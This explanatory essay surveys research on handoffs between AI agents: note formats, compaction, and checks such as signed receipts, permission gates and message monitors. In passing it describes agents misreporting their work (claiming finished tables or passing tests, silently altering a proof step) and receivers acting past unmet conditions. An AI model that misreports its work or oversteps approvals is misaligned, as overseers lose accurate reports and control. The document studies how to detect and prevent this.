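Sharing the right facts does not guarantee that the combined result makes sense. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, illustrates this with three agents that each choose a value, A, B or C, which can be 0 or 1. The agents compare their choices in pairs, and each pair has one rule:

A = B  B = C  A ≠ C

Any two of the rules A = B, B = C and A ≠ C can hold together. For example, A = 0, B = 0 and C = 1 satisfies the first and third. But no choice satisfies all three, because the first two imply that A = C.

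An orchestrator can miss a contradiction between agents' conclusions if it compares them only two at a time. For example, when matching customer records, one agent may conclude that records A and B belong to the same person, another that B and C do, and a third that A and C belong to different people. Any two of these conclusions are consistent, but the three cannot all be true, even if each is reasonable given what the agent saw.

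Pairwise checks are enough when the overlaps between agents form a tree, as in a chain or a team whose members share information only with an orchestrator. They can fail when the overlaps form a loop. This favours a central orchestrator, provided it holds the shared facts themselves and not just summaries.

Agents that share a budget can exceed it even when none of them makes a mistake. If two agents share a budget of 10 units and have spent nothing, each can reasonably spend 6, which brings the total to 12. Heng tested this with teams running on gpt-6-sol that had 20 commands to share. The teams exceeded the limit in all five ordinary runs and in four of five when they could see the running total. When software refused the 21st command, no team exceeded the limit. Five runs per condition are few, but they suggest that a team can see the running total and still act as if nobody were responsible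 for it.

In another experiment, agents matched terms from different technical vocabularies. When each agent saw only some of the vocabularies, the merged matches contained a hidden contradiction in 9 of 40 tasks, while an agent that saw all of them produced none. Checking the whole network removed all nine contradictions, but the repairs made the matches less accurate.

Heng also shows that a strong model cannot make up for a fact that no agent has. Three teams had changed one setting many times, and gpt-6-sol had to use a log to name the setting's current version. With the last event hidden, it was right in 12 to 17 of 40 cases, compared with about 13 expected from guessing. More reasoning, a reviewer and voting did not help, but adding one sentence that named the current version made all 40 answers correct. Claude Haiku 5.5 usually assumed that the hidden event had changed nothing. A merging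 agent could easily make the same mistake when a report doesn't mention a change.

Faults in a combined record can go unnoticed when the next question does not depend on them. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) divided medical histories and disaster reports among agents, then measured how accurately the team answered questions and how well it reconstructed the full record. Even when every fact was reliable, dividing the facts reduced reconstruction quality by about 34% but answer accuracy by only 7% to 12%. In a harder medical test with some planted false information, GPT-5 answered 86.2% of questions correctly but scored 33.2% on reconstruction.

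A correct answer drawn from a combined record is weak evidence that the record is safe to pass on, because the next agent may need a different part of it. When Wan and colleagues had a model write broader treatment plans from records that still contained errors, 43% of the plans were inconsistent with those based on the correct record.

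## Full records, free-text notes and fixed fields compared

A handoff can range from passing on only the files to passing on the full record. For each form, the table lists what the receiver sees, what resources the handoff uses and what information can be lost.

| Form | What the receiver sees | Main cost | What can still go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files alone | The current state of the work | The receiver has to work out what the sender did and why | Failed attempts, test results, reasons and rules |
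| Full record | Every action and result so far | A longer context at every step | Nothing at first, but the receiver may overlook a fact, and a long record may not fit |
| Free-text summary | What the writer thought important | Another model call to write it | Anything the writer omits or misstates |
| Note with fixed fields | An entry under each heading | The same call, plus the work of choosing the fields | Anything that no field asks for or that an entry leaves vague |
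| Short note with references | A summary and the location of the evidence | Storage, and extra steps to open files | Anything the receiver has no reason to look up |

### Taking over 75 coding tasks

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) tested all of these except the note with references. They used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with tests that show whether a fix works. The tasks would take a person between 15 minutes and four hours. The model Qwen3.6-27B started each task, and the researchers saved the state of the files after its first change to the code, after the first test result that followed, and after its first change in response to a failed test. All 75 runs reached the first two points, but only 31 reached the third, which gave 181 interruption points in total.

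Three models then took over from each point: the same Qwen model, Gemma 4 31B and the 24-billion-parameter Devstral Small 2. In every run, the model received the saved files and the original task description, along with either the full record, a free-text summary, a note with fixed fields or nothing else. That makes 181 × 4 × 3 = 2,172 runs. In the table, a step is one action by the model or one result from a tool, and the last column gives the total text the model read across all its calls.

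| Receiver | Form | Tasks solved | Median steps | Median tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Files alone | 46.4% | 99 | 1,630,000 |
| | Full record | 52.5% | 41 | 811,000 |
| | Free-text summary | 51.4% | 53 | 602,000 |
| | Fixed fields | 50.8% | 55 | 660,000 |
| Gemma | Files alone | 42.5% | 49 | 738,000 |
| | Full record | 49.2% | 21 | 300,000 |
| | Free-text summary | 44.2% | 33 | 319,000 |
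| | Fixed fields | 43.6% | 39 | 317,000 |
| Devstral | Files alone | 34.3% | 175 | 3,940,000 |
| | Full record | 49.2% | 73 | 1,660,000 |
| | Free-text summary | 43.6% | 123 | 2,300,000 |
| | Fixed fields | 44.8% | 125 | 2,300,000 |

Giving the receiving agent any account of the earlier work cut its median number of steps by 20% to 59% compared with giving it only the files. KC and Budathoki call the extra work caused by a missing account "handoff debt", because the sender saves effort by not explaining itself and the receiver has to do more later. The reductions are somewhat smaller when each run is paired with the files-only run from the same interruption point. For Gemma with fixed fields, the 95% interval is then 1% to 18%. But none of the nine intervals includes zero, and the pattern held when the researchers repeated some of the runs and when they let Gemma and Devstral start the tasks.

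The gains in tasks solved were smaller and less consistent. The full record significantly raised the share solved for all three receivers, while the notes did so only for Devstral. Even for Devstral, the notes helped mostly by keeping it from breaking code that already worked. At 61 of the 181 interruption points, the sender's code already passed the official tests. Devstral left that code working 77.0% of the time with the files alone and 98.4% of the time with a free-text summary. These percentages imply that 13 of the 17 additional tasks it solved with a summary came from those 61 points. Only three came from the 110 points where the work was unfinished. At those 110 points, Gemma did slightly worse with either kind of note than with none.

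### Why the full record helped most

The first prompt had a median length of about 87,000 characters with the full record and 10,000 with either kind of note. In each case, about 7,200 characters were the task description and general instructions, so the notes were about 3,000 characters long and the record roughly 80,000. The record preserved exact commands, error messages and failed attempts, and nobody had to guess which of them would matter. In one task from the documentation tool Sphinx, the receiver succeeded with the full record and failed with the other three forms.

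The full record helped most where the sender had already seen a test fail. The files show that the sender changed a line, but not which test failed or what the change was meant to fix. In these cases, Devstral solved 19.4% of tasks with the files alone and 38.7% with the full record. After a first edit with no test result, the rates were 38.7% and 49.3%.

The model rereads a long record at every step, but the record can still require the fewest tokens overall if it saves enough steps. Devstral read fewer tokens in total with the full record than with a summary. Qwen read fewer with the summary, because it needed only 12 more steps than with the full record. These totals exclude the tokens used to write the notes.

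The records were also short. At about four characters per token, 87,000 characters is about 22,000 tokens, which fits in any current model's context window. In the ledger experiment by Anchan and Sen, a single agent's failure rate rose steeply as its context grew well beyond 20,000 tokens, so the full record's advantage may shrink or reverse in longer jobs. KC and Budathoki already saw some receivers spend effort separating old dead ends from useful evidence.

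### Fixed fields for the database migration

KC and Budathoki's note has 14 fields. Software fills in seven from the logs and saved files, and a model writes the other seven. The table applies the fields to the invented migration, with database tables in place of source files.

| Field | Filled in by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Change state | Software | New database changed |
| Changed source files | Software | 12 tables copied. "invoices" and "refunds" started |
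| Other files left behind | Software | None recorded |
| Test outcome after the latest change | Software | No check since 13:52 |
| Latest test command | Software | Compare row counts |
| Latest test evidence | Software | Row counts match for 12 tables (13:15) |
| State of the work | Software | Needs completion |
| Understanding of the problem | Model | Copy 14 tables, then switch the website over once finance approves |
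| Work completed | Model | Copied 12 of 14 tables |
| Evidence observed | Model | 3% of rows in "orders" have no currency. 20 of them date from before 2019 |
| Failures observed | Model | Copies of "invoices" and "refunds" timed out |
| Remaining uncertainty | Model | Whether the missing currencies are euros |
| Rollback notes | Model | The two unfinished tables may contain partial data |
| Recommended next action | Model | Copy both tables again. Do not switch over, because finance has not approved |

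Some of these fields address faults from the original example. The guess about euros goes under "Remaining uncertainty", and software fills in the entry for finished tables, so a sender's miscount cannot change it.

However, none of the fields is for conditions or prohibitions. That did no harm in the experiment, because every receiver also had the original task description. The successor in the migration doesn't have one, so it learns of finance's condition only if the writer mentions it under another heading. A developer could add a field for each of the four parts of a blocker, but KC and Budathoki always supplied the requirements separately, so their results do not show whether receivers treat a requirement passed on in a fixed field as binding.

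### Why fixed fields did not beat free text

Out of 181 tasks, Qwen and Gemma each solved one more with free-text notes than with fixed fields, while Devstral solved two more with fixed fields.

The most likely reason is that the notes contained much the same information. The same model wrote both kinds from the same log, with the same 1,600-token limit. The free-text summaries also covered edits, tests, uncertainty and next steps, so the experiment mostly compared two layouts. This fits Liu's finding that access to the record helped a writer more than better instructions did.

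Results with fixed fields varied by task. The receiver solved another Sphinx task only with the fixed-field note, which identified the bug, the relevant test and the sender's doubts about its own partial fix. In a task from the testing tool pytest, the receiver succeeded with the full record and with free text but failed with fixed fields, because the entries didn't make clear whether the tests had passed.

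The fixed fields did not clearly beat free text, even though they may have had an unfair advantage. The researchers also use the label "needs completion" for saved files that fail the official tests. A real sender cannot run those tests, so if the software took the label from them, the note contained information that a real sender would not have.

KC and Budathoki recommend fixed fields mainly because notes with a consistent structure are easier to inspect, filter and reuse. This is a sensible reason, especially when a program has to find one entry among hundreds of notes, but they did not measure the benefit.

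### Short contexts with stronger models

KC and Budathoki's receivers were fairly small models. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) compared full histories with compaction in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol on six sets of long tasks, including coding, web research and customer service. They forced the agents to compact at several limits between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens. Compaction changed accuracy by −3.7 to +5.6 percentage points for Opus and −3.3 to +4.4 for GPT. For each model, it lowered accuracy by more than two points in at most five of the 22 settings.

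The researchers also tried an extreme version in which the agent takes one action, updates its summary and starts again in an empty context. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus solved 70.2% of tasks this way, compared with 70.0% with its full history, and GPT solved 82.4%, compared with 84.4%. The agent's context typically peaked at 7,000 to 9,000 tokens. The agent was handing off to itself, and the conditions were favourable because every new context included the original task and, in coding, the files kept the results of earlier work.

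The savings depend on how a provider charges. Belcak and colleagues estimate that short contexts made the work 2.2 to 8.8 times cheaper, but they assume that a provider would pass on its lower computing costs. At published prices, the tightest context limit on SWE-bench Verified cut the cost of the Opus runs from $420 to $313 but raised the cost of the GPT runs from $168 to $203. GPT wrote more text when it had to compact, and more of what it read was new text, which did not qualify for the discount on repeated text.

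According to Belcak and colleagues, faithful summaries of the history did not work best. The most useful notes were briefs for the remaining work, with these contents:

- the original task, copied word for word or nearly so
- what the agent is doing now and what it intends to do next
- a plan, a list of requirements for calling the task complete, and any information or file references that these depend on

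They give no figures for this comparison, but the list includes something that KC and Budathoki's fields lack, namely the requirements.

### Notes that point to stored evidence

Belcak and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly tosses a coin and may later have to report any one of the results. A short summary can't hold them all, but if software stores every message in a searchable file, the agent can look up the result it needs, and the summary only needs to include the file's location.

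The paper reports a similar test on long documents, but none on an agent's own history. The agent searched each document as a saved file instead of having it all in context. Compared with reading everything at once, accuracy ranged from 0.4 points lower to 40 points higher for Opus, and from 1 to 31 points higher for GPT. Some documents were longer than Opus's context window, which may explain the largest gains.

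In those tests, the agent had a question and knew that the answer was in the file, but an agent receiving a handoff may not know that it is missing anything. A note that reads "see the migration guide" lets the successor find finance's condition but gives it no reason to look for it. "Do not switch over before reading section 4 of the migration guide" would give it a reason. Consistent with this, the agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied tended to ask a colleague for a document only when their instructions named it. References therefore work well for passing on details but poorly for prohibitions.

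### Approved documents in MarkovSim

Lei and colleagues' engineering pipeline, MarkovSim, combines fixed fields with stored evidence. The problem specification is a folder with a written description and any drawings or data files it refers to. The plan has a separate folder for each step, with an objective, an approach that lists the operations and values needed, and a way to verify the result. An engineer has to approve both the specification and the plan before the next agent can start.

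The third agent, which builds the simulation, also hands work over to itself. Whenever it moves between writing, checking and repairing a step, the software discards the agent's conversation. The new context contains the current step of the plan and an inventory of what the agent has built so far. Scripts, test results and diagnoses of failed attempts stay in files that the agent can open.

Lei and colleagues ran the pipeline three times on each of six engineering problems, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 16 of the 18 runs, the result was within 10% of the published value. Each fresh context started at about 11,000 tokens and none grew beyond 55,000, even in a run with 1,144 model calls.

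The main risk is that the planner drops or changes a requirement. The third agent works only from the plan, so it can carry out a faulty plan perfectly. Verifying the step may not expose the error, because the planner also wrote the criteria. The agent could apparently open the specification, which is still among the stored files, but it has no reason in its context to do so. In the migration, a plan that ends with "switch the website over" would have the same effect as a note that omits finance's condition.

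The engineer's approval is the main protection. In the tests, the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 played the engineer, with access to the original problem statement. It asked for corrections in 27 of 134 reviews, and all of them concerned the intended design, such as the direction of a load, rather than the software. Noticing such errors often requires the original statement as well as the plan.

Eight faults got past the check on their own step. Two arose because the plan lacked a detail that a later step needed, and the agent repaired both. In one of the two failed runs, steps that used different units were combined, and the attempted repair damaged the model. In the other, the reported stress had the wrong sign, which the reviewer also missed. Lei and colleagues did not test a version in which the third agent also received the specification, so it is unknown whether having it would have prevented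 any of the faults. They also did not compare their design with a free-text summary or a full history.

### What developers' current systems pass on

Companies that build tools for agents use different forms of handoff. Some pass on the whole conversation. Oracle's design adds a log of earlier agents' tool calls, with a fingerprint for each call, so that the next agent does not repeat a change. For example, if one agent has already refunded a customer, the log could stop the next agent from issuing a second refund. A summary would provide that protection only if it mentioned the refund.

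A whole conversation can also give the receiving agent too much. Subagents that inherit their orchestrator's history can find outdated or conflicting instructions in it that were meant for the orchestrator. *Add MultiAgentV2 root and subagent context hints*, a software change by the OpenAI developer jif-oai, addresses this by giving each subagent instructions for its own role.

Filters pass on only part of the full record. UK AISI's *Multi Agent*, documentation for the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute, describes one filter that removes tool calls from the history so that the receiver is not confused about which tools it has. Another filter returns only the receiver's last message to the shared conversation. Removing tool calls, which OpenAI's toolkit also allows, saves space but discards evidence, because the calls and their results support what the sender wrote. After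 filtering, the agent receiving the migration could read that the row counts match but could not see the counts.

Anthropic's subagents normally work from a written brief. Teaching slides from UT Austin present Anthropic's advice as four fields: objective, output, tools and boundaries. In the slides' example, a subagent must find out why a schedule is out of date and return the cause, the file and line that prove it, and one small fix. The boundaries field rules out redesigning the build system and sets a stopping point. KC and Budathoki's fields have no obvious place for a prohibition.

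A subagent may not receive all of a project's rules. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the built-in subagents for exploring code and making plans start without the project's CLAUDE.md files, where developers usually keep standing instructions. Anthropic leaves these files out to keep research fast and cheap. The exploring subagent cannot edit files, which limits the harm, but a plan made without the rules could still break them.

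A subagent that has used tens of thousands of tokens typically returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic Context Engineering*, an outside summary of the company's guidance. If a subagent stops because it has reached its turn limit, Anthropic's software marks the result as partial, so the orchestrator is notified that the work is unfinished even if the subagent's message omits this. The subagent's full record stays in a separate file.

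*How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025) describes how Anthropic's research assistant also uses references. Its subagents can save their work to external storage instead of sending all of it through the lead agent, which avoids one retelling. Anthropic reported that the assistant did 90.2% better than a single agent on an internal test, a figure Willison quotes in *Anthropic*. That result is for the whole design, so it does not show how much the references contributed.

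OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, recommends keeping test logs and other raw output out of the main conversation, where they can make requirements and decisions harder to find. For teams of agents, OpenAI lets the orchestrator decide how much of its conversation to copy to each subagent. The software compacts each agent's history separately, so a subagent that starts with the whole conversation may later work from its own summary of it.

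Messages between these agents have a fixed heading, which gives the message type, task and sender, followed by free text. A developer can see which agent wrote to which, but the developer's application receives the text encrypted, so the developer cannot read it to check for omissions.

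## Checking a handoff against its source

A schema check accepts all four faulty notes in the migration example because it reads only the note. Better checks compare the note with something outside it, such as the sender's log, the migration guide or the database. These checks need more access than a schema check, and none of them catches every fault.

### Why reading the note is not enough

The note with `"issues": []` would be correct if every row in the migration had a currency, but here it is wrong. A checker that has only the note gets the same text in both cases, so it is equally likely to flag the note in either. On notes like this, its detection rate therefore equals its false-alarm rate, however capable it is. It can catch an omission only if the note itself shows that something is missing, for example by reporting 12 of 14 tables and no plan for the other two.

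Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, tested a checker with this limitation. An orchestrator read a request with two mandatory requirements and wrote a note, two agents proposed settings, and a final agent made the decision. In some runs, software weakened or deleted a requirement on its way to the other agents. Without a check, gpt-oss-20b agents violated the original request in 83.3% of those runs. When a model checked each decision against the delivered note, the rate was still 83.3%. The check reduced the rate only from 100% to 94.4% for gemma-4-12b, but from 91.7% to 52.1% for Qwen3-8B, perhaps because Qwen3-8B also made mistakes a checker could detect.

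A digital signature exposed all of these changes, because altering a signed text invalidates the signature. But it can't reveal that a sender weakened a requirement while writing the note, because the sender signs the weakened version.

### Rules and tracer strings

The simplest check is a program that compares required fields with the log. In the migration, it would count the finished copies and compare that number with `tables_done`.

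Requirements are harder to check because they are written as sentences. Chen, Zhu and colleagues had the orchestrator quote each requirement word for word and translate it into a formula that a program could test. The program discarded any formula whose quotation did not appear in the request, then tested the final decision against the rest. If the decision failed, the agent could correct it once, and if it failed again, the system refused to act. Of 61 faulty decisions by Qwen3-8B agents, the program caught 78.7%, while a model given the same information caught 59.0% and raised many more false alarms. Agents using the other two models made too few faulty decisions for a useful comparison.

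The researchers later added a completeness check. It searches the request for words such as "must", "only" and "never", and stops the handoff if any sentence containing one has no valid entry in the list. The table shows the results when nobody tampered with the notes. The remaining runs ended without a decision.

| Check | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-12b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% faulty, 43.8% correct | 2.8% faulty, 97.2% correct | 8.3% faulty, 91.7% correct |
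| Rules | 14.6% faulty, 43.8% correct | 11.1% faulty, 63.9% correct | 16.7% faulty, 77.8% correct |
| Rules and completeness | 0% faulty, 35.4% correct | 2.8% faulty, 61.1% correct | 0% faulty, 77.8% correct |

For Qwen3-8B, the rules turned most of the faulty decisions into refusals. For gpt-oss-20b, all the checks together left the share of faulty decisions unchanged and reduced the number of correct ones by more than a third. In 22.2% of its runs the orchestrator produced no usable list, and in others the program enforced a requirement that the orchestrator had listed wrongly. When the researchers gave Qwen3-8B agents a correct list, no faulty decision got through. The quality of the list therefore matters more than the program that applies it. The completeness results are a best case, because the same generator produced the requests used to design the check and those used to test it.

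A tracer string is an even simpler check. A developer attaches an identifier such as COND-FIN-7 to a condition, and software searches the note for it. Mazumder and colleagues used such strings to measure how often agents drop a fact. The search can detect that a condition is missing but not that it has been weakened, because a note that reads "COND-FIN-7: finance would like to have a look" still passes.

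### Questions for a second model

A developer can test whether a reader would understand the note correctly by having a second model answer questions from the note alone and comparing its answers with the full record. Liu graded the notes in the relay experiment in a similar way.

The questions have to come from the record or a fixed list, because a model that has read only the note will ask about what the note contains. Sun and colleagues describe four parts of a blocker that suggest such a list: whether the receiver must stop, which condition is unmet, who can approve, and what the receiver may do in the meantime. A reader of the weakened migration note would probably answer that it may go ahead, which the guide contradicts. A fixed list works less well for unforeseen discoveries, such as the missing currencies.

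The second model may also misunderstand the record in the same way as the sender. The chance that a fault gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(sender misses) × P(checker misses, given that the sender missed)

Suppose the sender and the checker each overlook 10% of conditions. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of conditions get past both. If the checker overlooks 60% of the conditions that the sender overlooked, 6% get past both, although the checker's average error rate is still 10%. Similar models are likely to make mistakes on the same sentences. In OverclaimBench, a model restored a faulty proof step to its textbook form without mentioning the change, and another copy of that model could easily do the same. A checker helps more when it has evidence that the sender lacked or ignored, such as a new row count.

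### Tying claims to logged actions

Comparing every claim with the log takes more work, but it can catch misreports in free text. Yang and colleagues' detector used a language model to make this comparison and missed about one in eight unfaithful claims. Several systems from 2026 instead have software record the evidence as the agent works.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which software issues a signed receipt for each tool call. The receipt contains the number of results and key facts such as names and prices. The agent labels each claim in its report as observed, inferred, taken from an outside source, or an absence of results, and names the receipt that supports it. Software then checks each claim against its receipt. If a search returned three emails and the agent reports five, the numbers conflict.

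The test had 1,200 reports with an inserted error and 600 without.

| Method | Errors detected | False alarms | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts | 91% | 4% | 12 ms |
| Classifier trained on features of the text | 68% | 10% | 50 ms |
| Similarity between the claim and the tool's output | 52% | 18% | 1–2 s |
| Asking the model twice and comparing | 45% | 12% | 3–5 s |
| Search for suspicious patterns | 35% | 8% | 2 ms |

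The 91% may be slightly too high. Basu also gives a rate for each of six types of error, from 78.4% for invented sources to 94.2% for invented tool calls. The six types were equally common, so the overall rate should equal the average of the six rates, 87%. At either figure, receipts did much better than methods that examine only text. Basu warns that a misleading paraphrase can still go undetected.

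Receipts can also reveal omissions, because software can list every tool call that no claim mentions. That list would include the query that found the missing currencies. It is unclear how useful the list would be, because it would also include every routine query and the test did not include omissions.

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) attaches the evidence to the message. A separate service, which the agent cannot alter, records events such as a test run or a person's approval. The receiver's software then marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. For example, "The tests passed" counts as proven only if the program that ran the tests recorded the result. If the agent merely says so, the claim remains unproven. In a benchmark of 926 messages, the system accepted 10 of 712 false ones (1.4%) and marked 76 of 78 honest claims as proven. Checking a message took about a millisecond. Most of the false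 messages were forgeries or replays, which cooperating agents have no reason to send, but the system accepted none of those that misstated the outcome of a real action.

All ten errors involved outdated evidence. In five, the sender cited a passing test run even though the code had since changed and the test suite had then failed. In the other five, the sender cited a file it had since overwritten. Ghosh acknowledges that the system can prove that something happened, but not that it is still true or that nothing else happened, since the sender chooses which records to attach.

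Even a simple comparison can give an ambiguous result. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, checked ten announcements of completed software fixes on a platform run by agents. In four cases, the check did not find the promised code in the named file. But in two of these the code was in another file, in one it was in another directory, and in one the researchers could not reproduce the negative result. The study is therefore better evidence of inaccurate locations than of missing fixes.

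Some systems prepare evidence for a later decision. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) links each claim to the actions, files and checks behind it for a person to review. The paper gives examples but no detection rates. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a system that extracts claims from a finished run, carries out its own checks and returns a verdict with the evidence. On 445 runs of command-line tasks, the system outperformed the strongest model judge in the comparison, but it uses six model roles, so it is unlikely to be cheap to run.

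*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and finds that in most of them the log already contained evidence that could have prevented the failure. A problem was detected in only a third of the runs, and no response removed the faulty state. A check therefore has to be able to stop or correct the work as well as detect problems.

### Permission at the moment of action

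Checking an action just before it runs protects against a faulty handoff note and against a receiver that ignores a correct one. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) describes receivers that repeat an operation even though the note correctly records it as complete. Software can prevent this by comparing each action with a log of completed ones, but checking the note cannot, because the note is already correct.

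In one of Ghosh's examples, Alice approves refunds of up to $200 on a particular order for one hour. An agent's request for $120 succeeds, but a request for $500 fails. The agent cannot pass this permission on. If a person does allow a permission to be passed on, each agent that passes it on can narrow it but not widen it.

The experiment by Sun and colleagues showed that an authorisation check can stop the forbidden action and still leave the note damaged for the next reader. The check also applies only to actions that go through the checking software.

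### The checks applied to the database migration

A developer could combine these checks as follows:

1. Before the work starts, copy each binding condition from the request and the migration guide into a list. Give it an identifier, and record which action it restricts and who can lift it.
2. When the sender writes its note, compare the counts and status with the log and the conditions with the list.
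3. Have a second model answer fixed questions from the note alone. What is unfinished, what is forbidden, which problems exist, and what is unconfirmed? Compare its answers with the log.
4. Match the remaining claims with log entries, and mark each one as observed, inferred or unsupported.
5. Before any action that is hard to undo, have software check the conditions on the list and the current state of the database.

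| Fault | First step that catches it | How it could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Step 3. The log mentions rows without a currency, but the note lists no problems. | The first agent never ran the query, so the log contains no sign of the problem. |
| Weakening | Step 2. The wording differs from the condition on the list. | Nobody put the condition on the list, and the second model also reads it as optional. |
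| Lost doubt | Step 3. The note presents euros as a fact, but the log has "Not confirmed". | The sender also logged its guess as a fact. |
| Misreport | Step 2. The log shows 12 finished copies, not 14. | The program counts copies started instead of copies finished. |
| The receiver ignores the note | Step 5. Finance's approval is not on file. | The receiver can switch the website over without going through the software. |

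If step 2 required identical wording, it would also reject the sound note, which paraphrases the condition. The simplest remedy is to have software insert the condition from the list, so the sender never has to rewrite it.

### Checking a summary against the agent's next steps

All these checks need some idea of what will matter later. Slipstream, the compaction system by Chen, Pan and colleagues, gets this information from the agent's own next steps. About 90% of the compaction failures in their workloads were omissions. Checks against the source handle these badly, they argue, because they treat every fact in the source as equally important. Slipstream works as follows:

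1. When the history reaches a set length, a separate process begins to summarise it. Meanwhile, the agent continues with its full history.
2. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken a few more steps, on average 2.1 in web research and 3.7 in coding.
3. A judge model compares the summary with those steps. It gives one score from 0 to 10 for whether the summary supports the same plan, and another for whether it contains the facts the agent used.
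4. If the average of the two scores, after rounding, is at least 7, the agent continues from the summary plus its latest steps.
5. Otherwise, the system repairs the summary using the judge's explanation and the latest steps. If that fails, it falls back on ordinary compaction.

The agent's next steps are useful evidence because, unlike the steps after ordinary compaction, they do not depend on the summary.

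Chen, Pan and colleagues compared Slipstream with ordinary compaction at three history lengths for each model and task set. The table gives the range of success rates.

| Tasks | Agent | Ordinary compaction | Slipstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (SWE-bench Verified) | Qwen3.5-9B | 20.4–23.4% | 29.2–30.8% |
| Coding (SWE-bench Verified) | Seed-OSS-36B | 29.6–38.0% | 35.8–40.6% |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | Qwen3.5-9B | 52.7–55.3% | 57.3–58.0% |
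| Web research (BrowseComp) | Seed-OSS-36B | 46.7–52.0% | 48.7–53.3% |

Slipstream did better in all 12 comparisons, by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points. It also cut the total time by 11.3% to 39.7%, because the agent no longer waited for the summary. Judging and repairs took less than 1% of the time. The judge rejected 1.0–3.5% of summaries in web research and 5.4–8.5% in coding. With parallel summarising but no judge, success rates stayed close to those of ordinary compaction, so the improvement came from the check.

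A smaller judge from another model family did about as well. Qwen3.5-9B, as the coding agent, had success rates of 27.2–31.8% with a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge and 29.2–30.8% when it judged its own summaries. This suggests that the judge's evidence matters more than the choice of model, though the test did not directly measure whether the agent and judge miss the same errors.

Because the scoring rule uses an average, a summary that scores 10 for the plan and 4 for the facts passes with a 7, even though the judge's instructions define a 4 as missing key information that could confuse the agent.

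Checking a few steps also tests only the information the agent needs soon. Among the errors that changed the agent's behaviour, 97% first showed up within one step in web research and 88% within three steps in coding. But a prohibition may not matter for hundreds of steps. If the first migration agent had kept working while its note was being written, it would have tried to copy "invoices" again, which would have contradicted the claim that all 14 tables were done. It would have had no reason to mention finance, though, so the check would probably have missed the weakened condition.

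### Monitoring messages between agents

A monitor can check messages as agents send them. *BRIDGE* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of facts that each role has to supply. It tracks which agent produced, received and used each fact, and looks for facts that are missing, went to the wrong agent or arrived but were never used. It can then ask the sender for a missing fact or add an available one to the message. It releases the repaired message only after confirming the repair worked.

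BRIDGE also estimates whether a repair is likely to help. The researchers inserted faults into practice runs, continued each run with and without a repair, and recorded which version did better. At runtime, BRIDGE makes only the kinds of repair that helped in those runs.

Making only selected repairs worked better than making every available one. On one set of team tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash agents succeeded 63.3% of the time without a monitor and 75.6% with BRIDGE. When the system made every available repair, success fell to 56.7%, though the drop from 63.3% could be due to chance. Of the repairs BRIDGE skipped, 87.5% would have changed nothing. With GPT-5.6-Terra, BRIDGE raised success from 68.9% to 77.8% and used only 2% more tokens.

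BRIDGE's diagnoses were less impressive. On 562 traces from MAST, GPT-5.6-Terra reached an F1 score of 69.8% with BRIDGE, compared with 67.5% when given only the trace and a request to find faults. BRIDGE also used a third more tokens per trace. The F1 score does not show whether missed faults or false alarms were more common. The MAST labels may miss some omissions, and BRIDGE cannot detect a missing fact that is not on its list.

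Other monitors detect different problems. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on the logs of normal runs and raises an alarm when a new run looks unusual. This could catch an agent that repeats itself endlessly, but it might miss a note that omits finance's condition, because the note's length and tone can be normal. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) studies transmission faults, such as a message that arrives with text missing but triggers no error. *MIRROR* (2026) sends fingerprints of each message along several routes, which can reveal such damage without model calls. It assumes that the sender is honest, and it cannot detect the sender's own mistakes.

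### Whether checking repeats the work

An orchestrator delegates partly to avoid reading everything itself, so delegation saves no work if it must read every file and repeat every search to trust the result. This objection to full checking is strongest when an agent reports that nothing is wrong. In a security audit of 100 files, the orchestrator can quickly check a log to see whether the agent opened every file, but confirming that the files contain no flaw means reviewing them again.

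Many other results are much easier to check than to produce. Counting the rows in 14 tables takes far less time than copying them. Rule-based checks also use fewer tokens than model-based ones. For Qwen3-8B, adding a model as the deciding checker raised token use by about 51%, compared with 18% for the rule-based version without signatures. In tests of *MIRROR*, a model that judged the messages used 35 times as many tokens as the system without a check.

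False alarms also add work, and they make up a larger share of alarms when faults are rare. Suppose a check has the rates Basu reports, detecting 91% of errors and wrongly flagging 4% of sound handoffs. If 50 of 1,000 handoffs contain an error, it will flag about 46 faulty handoffs and 38 sound ones. If only 10 contain an error, it will flag about 9 faulty handoffs and 40 sound ones, so about four out of five alarms will be false.

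The usual reply to the objection is to check only binding requirements and actions that are hard to undo. Chen, Zhu and colleagues recommend that a person confirm requirements that authorise an irreversible action, though they did not test this. BRIDGE's results also support intervening selectively. For the migration, the developers could check finance's approval and the 14 row counts before the switch-over and leave the rest of the note unchecked.

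That choice would miss the guess about euros unless the developers also recognised that filling in the empty currency fields is hard to undo, because guessed values look like real ones. If the successor added a column marking the rows it had filled in, the developers could reverse the change later and would not need to check the guess beforehand.
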